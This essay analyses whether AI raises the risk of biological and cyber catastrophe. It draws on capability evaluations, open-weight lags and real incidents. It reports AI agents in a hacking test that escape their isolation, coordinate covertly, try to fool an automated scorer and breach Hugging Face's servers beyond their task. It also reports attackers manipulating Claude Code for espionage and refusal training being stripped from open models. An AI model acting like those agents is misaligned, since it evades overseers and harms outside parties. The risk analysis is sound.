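In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High", treating it as able to give dangerous biological help without having shown that it could. Transformer reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, which is as much a forecast about later models as a finding about GPT-5.2. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, it cited the model's demonstrated capabilities as the reason for strict protections, but said it was "not sure how uplift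 measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

Anthropic went further in two later statements. In June 2026 it assessed that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and in September 2026 it said that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. These are claims about what the models can do, rather than precautions taken in case they can. They are still judgments, because the company has to infer from tests that stop well short of a weapon how much the model would help a real attacker.

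Only the completion rates in the bench trial measure laboratory work. The novices' accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the UK institute's odds for protocols and the plan scores that Gupta and colleagues collected all measure work on paper or on a screen. The bench trial found no clear effect, which doesn't contradict the judgment that Opus 5.5 has crossed a threshold, because the model is about a year newer than most of those in the trial. That judgment makes repeating the trial more urgent.

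The credibility of a company's claims about its models depends partly on its incentives. An admission that a model could help people make weapons is more credible than a denial, because it invites regulation and means paying for safeguards. But such a warning also advertises the model's capabilities. Outside researchers could settle whether the claims are true by testing the same models with the safeguards off.

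### Real attacks

Real attacks would be the best evidence, but there have been too few to learn from. Transformer reported in early 2026 that no attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon had happened. It quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, successful or failed. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

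Serious attacks are so rare that a few years without one provide almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Suppose serious attacks normally happen once a decade and AI has doubled the rate. The chance of seeing none in three years would then be 55 percent, compared with 74 percent if AI had made no difference.

Batalis draws a different lesson from the record. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet hardly any of the recipients attack anyone. She concludes that having the skill does not necessarily make people want to use it. That is surely right, but it doesn't show that skill is unimportant as a barrier. Thirty years of such doctorates come to about 300,000 people. If one person in a million is willing to commit mass murder, the expected number of willing people in this group is 0.3. We should therefore expect no attacks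 by trained biologists, even if a lack of skill is all that holds back the thousands of willing people outside the profession.

### Helping experts and helping beginners

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worry more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A resentful virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. Google and Anthropic had experts test their models in mock attack projects, and Transformer reports that the models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgment. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) offers some laboratory evidence that AI can help trained scientists, reporting that changes suggested by GPT-5 made a standard procedure 79 times more efficient.

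For a Type-1 vulnerability, however, helping experts and helping beginners have very different consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people have the training to make an agent that would devastate civilization, and that one in a million is willing to do it. The expected number of willing experts is then 0.05. If AI raises an expert's chance of success from 10 to 50 percent, the expected number of successes rises fivefold, from 0.005 to 0.025, but there is still a 97.5 percent chance that no one succeeds. Suppose instead that AI gives 50 million beginners a 10 percent chance each. At the same rate of willingness, 50 of them would be willing, five would be expected to succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be over 99 percent.

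Only the second case fits Bostrom's definition, which requires devastation to be extremely likely. Even poor coaching from AI would be enough to create the vulnerability if it reached enough people and nothing else stopped them. Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced attackers, so on its own it is evidence of higher risk from a small number of people rather than of a Type-1 vulnerability. The same help could also make state weapons programs more dangerous, which would come closer to Bostrom's Type 2a.

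Help for experts still matters to the argument because they will probably be the first to benefit. They can spot a model's errors and already have the practical skills that it can't supply. Nobody knows how much training a person needs to benefit, for example whether a laboratory technician or a recent biology graduate has enough. METR calls for trials with experts but warns that these will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define in research that nobody has done before.

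The bench trial can't fill this gap. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on participants' earlier experience of biology. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, so they were comparing only beginners.

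## Evidence from cyberattacks

People in the bench trial could ask AI for advice, but they still had to grow the cells themselves. Hacking requires no such physical work, so an AI agent can carry out the whole attack. Cyberattacks therefore fit both readings of AI's role. Hacking is much older than modern AI, and AI lowers the barrier to it, but when an agent does the hacking, the agent is also the weapon.

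### From advice to execution

Cyberattacks differ in how much of the work AI does. At one end, a person asks a chatbot how a kind of security flaw works and then does the hacking alone. Further along, AI writes a program that exploits a flaw, and the person picks a target and runs the program against it. At the far end, the person only names a goal, and an AI agent explores the network, writes the programs it needs and changes its approach when something fails.

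AI's role in real cyberattacks has grown from helping attackers to carrying out an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that earlier attackers used AI to write code or deceptive emails or to automate single tasks, but that a system of agents carried out the whole intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The removal, substitution and control tests give different answers along the range.

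| What the AI does | What causes the harm? | Could hired experts do the same? | Would restricting materials stop it? | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | The attacker's own work | Yes | No | Threshold-lowering |
| Writes attack programs | A program that runs without the AI | Yes | No | Threshold-lowering |
| Carries out the operation | The running agent | Yes for one network, hardly for thousands at once | No | Weapon |

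The control test gives the same answer in every row, because hacking has no plutonium.

The removal test distinguishes between using AI to write an attack program and using it to carry out an operation. Once AI has written a program, people can copy it and use it for years without any AI, so the weapon is the program, not the AI that made it. When an AI agent is carrying out the operation, switching it off halfway through stops the attack.

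Hired experts can replace the AI agent only on small jobs. Anyone with enough money can hire a skilled hacker for half a week, or about 20 hours of work. Hardly anyone except a state could hire several hundred hackers for a weekend, and all of them would have to know at least part of the plan.

### Simulated attacks

The best public measurements of what AI agents can do alone come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has built simulated networks for practicing attacks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

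In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. But the later version also solved a second range, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

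Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably succeed more often.

These networks were easy targets. They were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The agent also was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

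A rough calculation shows how much defenders could matter. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 60 percent of the time would mean succeeding at each step 98.4 percent of the time. Now suppose that defenders have a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping the agent at each step. The completion rate falls from 60 percent to about 12 percent:

$$0.6 \times 0.95^{32} \approx 0.12$$

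That would be a great improvement for the owner of one network. But an attacker who could afford to send copies of the agent against a thousand similar networks would still expect to take over more than a hundred of them, unless the first owners to notice warned the rest. (In practice, steps are not equally hard, and models tend to get stuck on particular ones.)

AISI also tracks progress on a larger set of shorter tasks. For each model, it estimates the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both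 trends.

A separate study by the research firm Lyptus found a similar acceleration, with AI's offensive cyber capabilities doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

The trend is clear, but the newest figures are hard to interpret because the tests are now almost too easy for the models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI also timed human experts on only just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

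In the formula for expected harm, all of this is evidence about *s*, the chance of success, and about how little skill the user needs. It is much weaker evidence about *h*, the harm from one success. An agent that can do a week of a hacker's work in one go is more useful to an attacker than one that can do only an hour's worth, but the damage depends on the target.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

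OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on a scale that comes close to the two readings. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
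- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

In OpenAI's framework, High capability makes existing threats worse, whereas Critical capability poses a "qualitatively new threat vector". The framework adds that a Critical model could lead to catastrophe from "unilateral actors", which is close to Bostrom's description of a Type-1 vulnerability. However, neither condition specifies how many people can use the model, so a model that never left OpenAI's own computers could be Critical.

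OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, as a precaution, it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. By September 1, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later, at first limiting access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

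The published evidence is mostly about finding software flaws. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws in one browser component, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an assessment led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

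These are strong results for that kind of software, but OpenAI was extrapolating when it claimed the same for "many" critical systems, and it was describing its own product. The control systems in power stations and waterworks differ greatly from browsers. They may well be easier targets, since browser makers spend so much on security, but the published tests don't include them.

### An espionage campaign

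People have already used an AI agent to attack real targets. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its models, which it disclosed two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of breaking in. They targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic says with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

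The campaign is good evidence that an agent can serve as a weapon, in that it can do roughly what its users want, but weaker evidence that many actors can use one. Claude Code is a commercial product, so the attackers did not need a secret model or their own chips, though they had to manipulate it into helping. But a state-sponsored group presumably already had skilled hackers. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, which matters a great deal to an intelligence service.

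A beginner would gain as much only if the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the work were easy. It may include the hardest tasks, such as choosing targets or noticing that the agent has made something up, in which case most beginners would still fail. The attackers' aims also limited the harm, because spies generally want the networks they enter to keep running.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

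Many agents with these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most agents already had the answers by cheating, but had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any score.

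The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after that disclosure, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day.

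Only OpenAI, with an unreleased model and an enormous amount of computing power, was able to use this system. The 700 agents should therefore not be counted as 700 attackers, and the breach does not show that many actors can use such a system. OpenAI forecasts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities.

The members of the five-person teams in Bostrom's scenarios would have to find one another, and any of them could go to the police. The agents found one another within hours and divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. A single user with enough money might get such a team without recruiting anyone.

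The breach does show a system acting outside its instructions. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined anyway. A few declined. One objection is that people had told these models to hack and had switched off many of their usual safeguards, so the breach was a hacking exercise that went beyond its boundary. That makes it poor evidence about how an ordinary office assistant would behave, but it is still good evidence that a boundary engineers had tested may not hold, since the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

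Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They took no payment from OpenAI and spent a total of six days examining transcripts at its offices. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The chance of losing control of a system depends on its training and its setup. After the breach, OpenAI built a test with hard ExploitGym tasks and bait targets in the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went after these targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The company also found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce this behavior more than a hundredfold. These improvements are large, but the test was modeled on an incident that had already happened, and OpenAI says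 future incidents may look different.

Neither of the two real events fully fits the reading of AI as the weapon. The spies had hostile aims, but they were a state-sponsored group and had no interest in general destruction. At Hugging Face the agents did everything themselves, but nobody wanted the attack. So far there have been only weak attempts at the vandal's attack, in which someone tells a capable agent to wreck whatever it can reach. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed to cause harm and that achieved nothing. Whoever set it up may have meant it as a stunt, but it shows that people will give an agent such instructions when doing so is easy and seems harmless.

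### The distance to devastation

These events were break-ins and data thefts, and none came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Even the "severe harm" that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent begins at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bostrom's economic threshold is a loss of over half of world GDP for more than a decade. World GDP is more than $100 trillion a year, so that loss would exceed $500 trillion, more than a thousand times as much as $500 billion in damage.

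The small harm at Hugging Face is a poor guide to the worst case, because destruction was not the aim. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Someone with the same system who was intent on destruction could have done more damage, though how much more would depend on what they could reach.

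A cyberattack would have to physically damage equipment to halve world output for a decade, because owners can restore most computers from backups in days or weeks. The Stuxnet program physically damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but developing it took the resources of a state. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attacks on power grids could ruin equipment that takes years to replace, and that AI could let much smaller groups carry out such attacks.

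Even so, replacements would have to arrive very slowly for the slump to last more than a decade. Suppose that world output is proportional to the amount of some vital equipment that still works. An attack destroys all of it in every country, and factories can replace 10 percent of the original stock each year. Output is then back to half its old level after five years. It stays below half for more than a decade only if factories replace less than 5 percent a year. A real recovery could be slower, because a damaged grid could reduce output by more than the share of equipment lost, and the factories that make new equipment need electricity too. But people would also repair the most important connections first, and a crisis of this size would bring a huge effort to build more factories.

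The attack would also have to work in many countries at about the same time. Their grids and waterworks use equipment of different ages from different makers, and staff can run some of it by hand. A single flaw is unlikely to be enough, so the attackers would need many. A model that can find unknown flaws across "many" systems would therefore be more worrying than one that is very good at attacking a single kind. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is directly relevant because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The later version of Mythos Preview solved the range, but like the other range, it had no defenders.

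Many smaller attacks are a less likely route. Even if each did $1 billion of damage, which would be exceptionally costly, it would take 500,000 of them to reach $500 trillion. An apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people would each have to succeed more than 60 times. AI agents might let them make that many attempts, but their methods would stop working. A kitchen-sink bomb works as well the hundredth time as the first, whereas a cyberattack often reveals the flaw it used, and the owners of similar systems can then repair or disconnect them. The attackers would have to keep finding new flaws faster than the world repaired old ones. Criminals who hack for money far outnumber people who want to end civilization, but they need a working economy to steal from.

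A cyberattack could in principle reach the threshold for deaths sooner than the economic one, because people can die within weeks of losing clean water and food deliveries. A power failure that engineers repaired within a year could kill on a vast scale even though it would have little effect on GDP over a decade. But killing 1.2 billion people, more than three times the population of the United States, would take months without food or water across several of the world's most populous countries. The attack would have to be as widespread as one that reached the economic threshold, and emergency supplies would also have to fail.

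A cyberattack might also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, which raises the risk that great powers escalate a conflict by mistake. In the Hugging Face breach, a mild example, five days passed between the victim's public disclosure and OpenAI's announcement that the agents were its own. That would be a very long delay if the target were a military network during a crisis. Generous and colleagues list the disruption of nuclear command systems among the AI-related threats that analysts are studying. If that started a war, nearly all the deaths would come from arsenals that states already had. The AI would count as the weapon under the removal test, which leaves those arsenals in place because the attacker didn't have to build them. But the disaster would depend on how a few governments reacted, so it would resemble Bostrom's Type 2a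 more than a homemade bomb.

Epoch AI, a research organization, reports that some people point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is fair evidence that releasing such a model does not quickly lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if people who wanted a catastrophe had a stronger model without safeguards, because most GPT-5.5 users had neither the desire to cause one nor an unrestricted version of the model.

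### Finding and repairing flaws

An AI system that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. Astra used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the maintainers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. AISI says defenders using recent models have reported significant advances in finding flaws.

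Software defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. If AI became good enough to find nearly all serious flaws before release, attackers with the same AI would have little left to find. No comparable defense exists against a homemade nuclear bomb, because it doesn't depend on a flaw that defenders can fix.

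Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a defender has to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attacks well. But infrastructure operators may leave known flaws open for years or even decades, because the machinery cannot stop for an update, other equipment depends on the old version, or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

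The outcome therefore depends more on how soon repairs are installed than on who finds flaws faster. Suppose AI lets a software maker find and repair a flaw in a week. Releasing the repair reveals the flaw, so attackers have two days to exploit it in a browser that updates two days later, but five years in a waterworks that takes five years to update. AI makes such delays more dangerous because it can build attacks from known flaws. Astra did this perfectly in OpenAI's first test, although some familiarity with the material may have helped. AI therefore protects infrastructure software, whose failure could cause the most deaths, less well than software that is updated quickly. Infrastructure also needs slower and more expensive protection, such as keeping control systems off the internet, stocking spare equipment and training staff to run it by hand.

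A defense also helps only if it is switched on. OpenAI had software that reads agents' recorded reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the ExploitGym tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this meant.

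Hugging Face made better use of AI, both to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it afterward. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Axios reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines without those restrictions. Anyone with the hardware can do the same, and AISI finds that the gap between open-weight and leading models on hacking tests has narrowed since 2025, when it measured 6 to 10 months.

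## Who can obtain the capability, and where it can be stopped

A dangerous technology rarely reaches everyone at once. Bostrom points out that some black balls might be difficult to use at first and need special equipment, so for several years only a small, identifiable group could use them, such as bioscientists in a particular type of laboratory. During that time, employers could screen applicants for those jobs, and governments could prepare more lasting protection.

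Before a company releases an AI model, only its staff and chosen testers can use it. After the release, customers can use it too, but the company can still watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls stop working once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone with the hardware can then run a copy in private. How long that takes matters whether AI lowers the barriers to other weapons or is itself the weapon, because either case is a Type-1 vulnerability only if many people have the capability.

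### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure is only a rough guide.

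On hacking tests, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier is similar or slightly longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for the next version, GLM-5.3. The two organizations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag is growing again.

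Open models may be further behind on the hardest tasks. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

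AISI also warns against applying its figures to abilities other than hacking, so they cannot be used to estimate how soon an open model could coach a beginner through laboratory work as well as the best closed model can.

Large open models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them for a while. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor matched the best performance of a year earlier or less. If these trends hold, developers can screen users of a given level of ability for about half a year, and the ability reaches home computers within about a year, whereas Bostrom was thinking of several years.

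### Withholding the weights

The lag is this short only because a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing the weights of their best models. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Some of the companies have become more cautious since then. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its main Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them.

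Two months earlier, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that the government had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had called for both in a single speech in July. The draft ban suggests that the government is moving toward control, but the ministry has not yet put the ban into force.

Withholding weights works only if everyone with a comparable model does it. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each act alone, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose six companies have a dangerous model and each independently has a 20 percent chance per year of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes within a year is 74 percent. Nobody can reverse the release afterward, and governments can do little about it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of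 Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The White House has a voluntary process for reviewing closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

American companies restrict access to their strongest models. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily, publishing the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

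Restricted release is the closest thing AI has to Bostrom's screened laboratory. By limiting access to a few testers, it may also slow down imitators, who can train a cheaper model to copy a stronger one's answers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says fear of such copying, called distillation, is one reason leading American companies don't open even their older models. But restricted release can't stop a rival from reaching the same level independently and publishing the result.

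Restrictions also shut out some defenders, as Hugging Face found during the July breach, when it had to fall back on an open model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are fair. An open model clearly helped one technically skilled company, but that doesn't show that open models would help an organization that takes years to install a fix.

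### Safeguards on a published model

A company could publish a model that refuses dangerous requests, but other people may be able to remove its safeguards. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues found that people could do this cheaply with a published language model, and Nielsen cites the result as a reason not to rely on such safeguards. That model is now out of date, but safeguards on published models were still weak in 2026.

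AISI says people with access to the weights can often easily undo a model's refusal training. When it tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past these refusals with little effort. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block such work at all. Companies that run their own models can also monitor and ban users, but once the weights are public, these measures no longer cover everyone. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which says that modifying a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks.

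People already misuse these models. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

A better method may be to build models without the dangerous ability, since removing a model's refusals doesn't give it an ability it never had. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences from the Arc Institute. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) out of the training data. As a result, the model performs extremely poorly when asked for viruses that infect people. But the developers warn that further training could undo this, and Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would.

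Restoring an ability takes more data and skill than removing a refusal, so this method probably stops most beginners at first. But it would no longer stop anyone if one expert restored the ability and published the altered model. The same applies to the hacking abilities that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced.

### Prices and computing power

Anyone who downloads a model still has to pay to run it. Researchers disagree about how fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling, and AISI's figures show how much the estimated rate depends on which models and tasks are compared.

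| Work | Earlier closed model | Later open model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| A hacking task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| A full-length attempt on a simulated network | Opus 4.5: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |

In each pair, the open model came out four to seven months later. AISI used advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. The ratios for single tasks exclude any task that either model sometimes failed. They show that routine hacking is getting cheaper, but they don't measure the price of work that only the best models can do.

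The most ambitious projects can cost more even as tokens get cheaper, because they use more agents for longer. For example, 10,000 full-length attempts would cost about $850,000 at Opus 4.5's price and $460,000 at GLM-5.2's. Few lone attackers could afford that, but a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could. A single attempt costs less than $100, so money is hardly an obstacle to attacking one network.

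Computing power therefore limits the size of an attack more than the number of people who can start one. Governments could control a system that needed a whole data center by supervising data centers, but would have much more trouble controlling one that ran on a few rented processors. Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive, but thinks that if an expensive one is possible, cheap ones will probably follow.

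The computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability has already fallen. Epoch AI's table of models shows that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. (Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's training computation as speculative.) A limit that applied only to models trained with at least as much computation as GPT-5 would not have covered Kimi K2.5.

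### What the attacker still needs

Governments and companies can also leave the model alone and control what an attacker needs besides it.

| Means of attack | What the attacker still needs | Who can withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Plutonium or enriched uranium | The states that produce it | An easier way to make the material |
| Engineered pathogen | DNA, equipment and a laboratory | Suppliers | One supplier that doesn't check its customers |
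| Program that exploits a known flaw | Computers without the repair | The computers' owners | Slow updates |
| Vandal's AI agent | Any vulnerable system it can reach | No single supplier or owner | Too many systems to secure |

Fissile material is the clearest case of successful control. Nielsen says nuclear-armed states still control it somewhat well, and an AI system that only explains bomb designs does not weaken that control.

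Bostrom proposes creating a similar bottleneck in biology. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. They could also track key equipment, expand background checks on laboratory staff and require suppliers to check who their customers are. Having few suppliers matters because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check its customers.

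How strict such controls would have to be depends on how much AI helps. In the earlier invented example, AI helped with three of five steps and made a project 19 times as likely to succeed. To cancel that gain, suppliers would have to block about 95 percent of the dangerous purchases that now go through. In the example with five obstacles, AI help with four of them made success about 4,000 times as likely, so suppliers could allow only one in 4,000 of those purchases. Controls on plutonium may be that good, since no private group is known to have had a bomb. Biological supplies would be much harder to control, because hospitals and universities need many of the same things every day.

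Suppliers can also share information with the police, so refusing an order is more useful than refusing a question to a chatbot. Someone refused by a chatbot can switch to an open model in private, but a suspicious order may leave a name, an address or a payment record. Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria for this reason.

If AI makes existing weapons easier to build, controls on materials can work as long as some physical bottleneck remains. They do little when AI is itself the weapon, because the only thing a supplier could refuse to sell the vandal is computing time, and the vandal's use of it looks like anyone else's. Bostrom similarly argues that restricting the materials for his homemade bomb would be useless if they were already everywhere when someone discovered the danger.

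The vandal's agent does need targets it can break into, and their owners can repair them. The evidence from Firefox is encouraging. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and Mozilla's better methods of directing them.

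But each repair also reveals a flaw to attackers before everyone has installed it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox repairs, and 8 from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 also built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

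### Safe matches and the fire code

Nielsen thinks people put too much effort into controlling the AI model. Societies protect themselves from fire by using fire-resistant materials, watching for fires and enforcing a fire code that many people dislike, rather than by inventing matches that can't burn the wrong things. He thinks they should deal with dangerous knowledge in the same way, by making the world outside the AI system harder to damage.

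His argument doesn't depend only on how easily people can remove safeguards. Even if nobody could, armed forces and companies would have reasons to build models without them. A gene-therapy company, for example, would want a model with the knowledge of human viruses that Evo 2 lacks.

The comparison is slightly flawed because safety matches exist. They light only on a prepared surface, which prevents accidental fires but not arson. Safeguards on open-weight models may work similarly. They could stop a careless researcher from starting something dangerous by mistake, but not a vandal who removed the safeguards first.

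People also developed the fire code over a very long time, by learning from fires that destroyed buildings or towns but left most of civilization standing, and nobody could learn from bio-doom that way. Nielsen admits that making the outside world safe is much slower and more expensive than making an AI system safe, and that companies have less reason to pay for it. An airline loses customers when its planes crash, but an AI company may lose nothing when someone misuses knowledge that its model helped to uncover.

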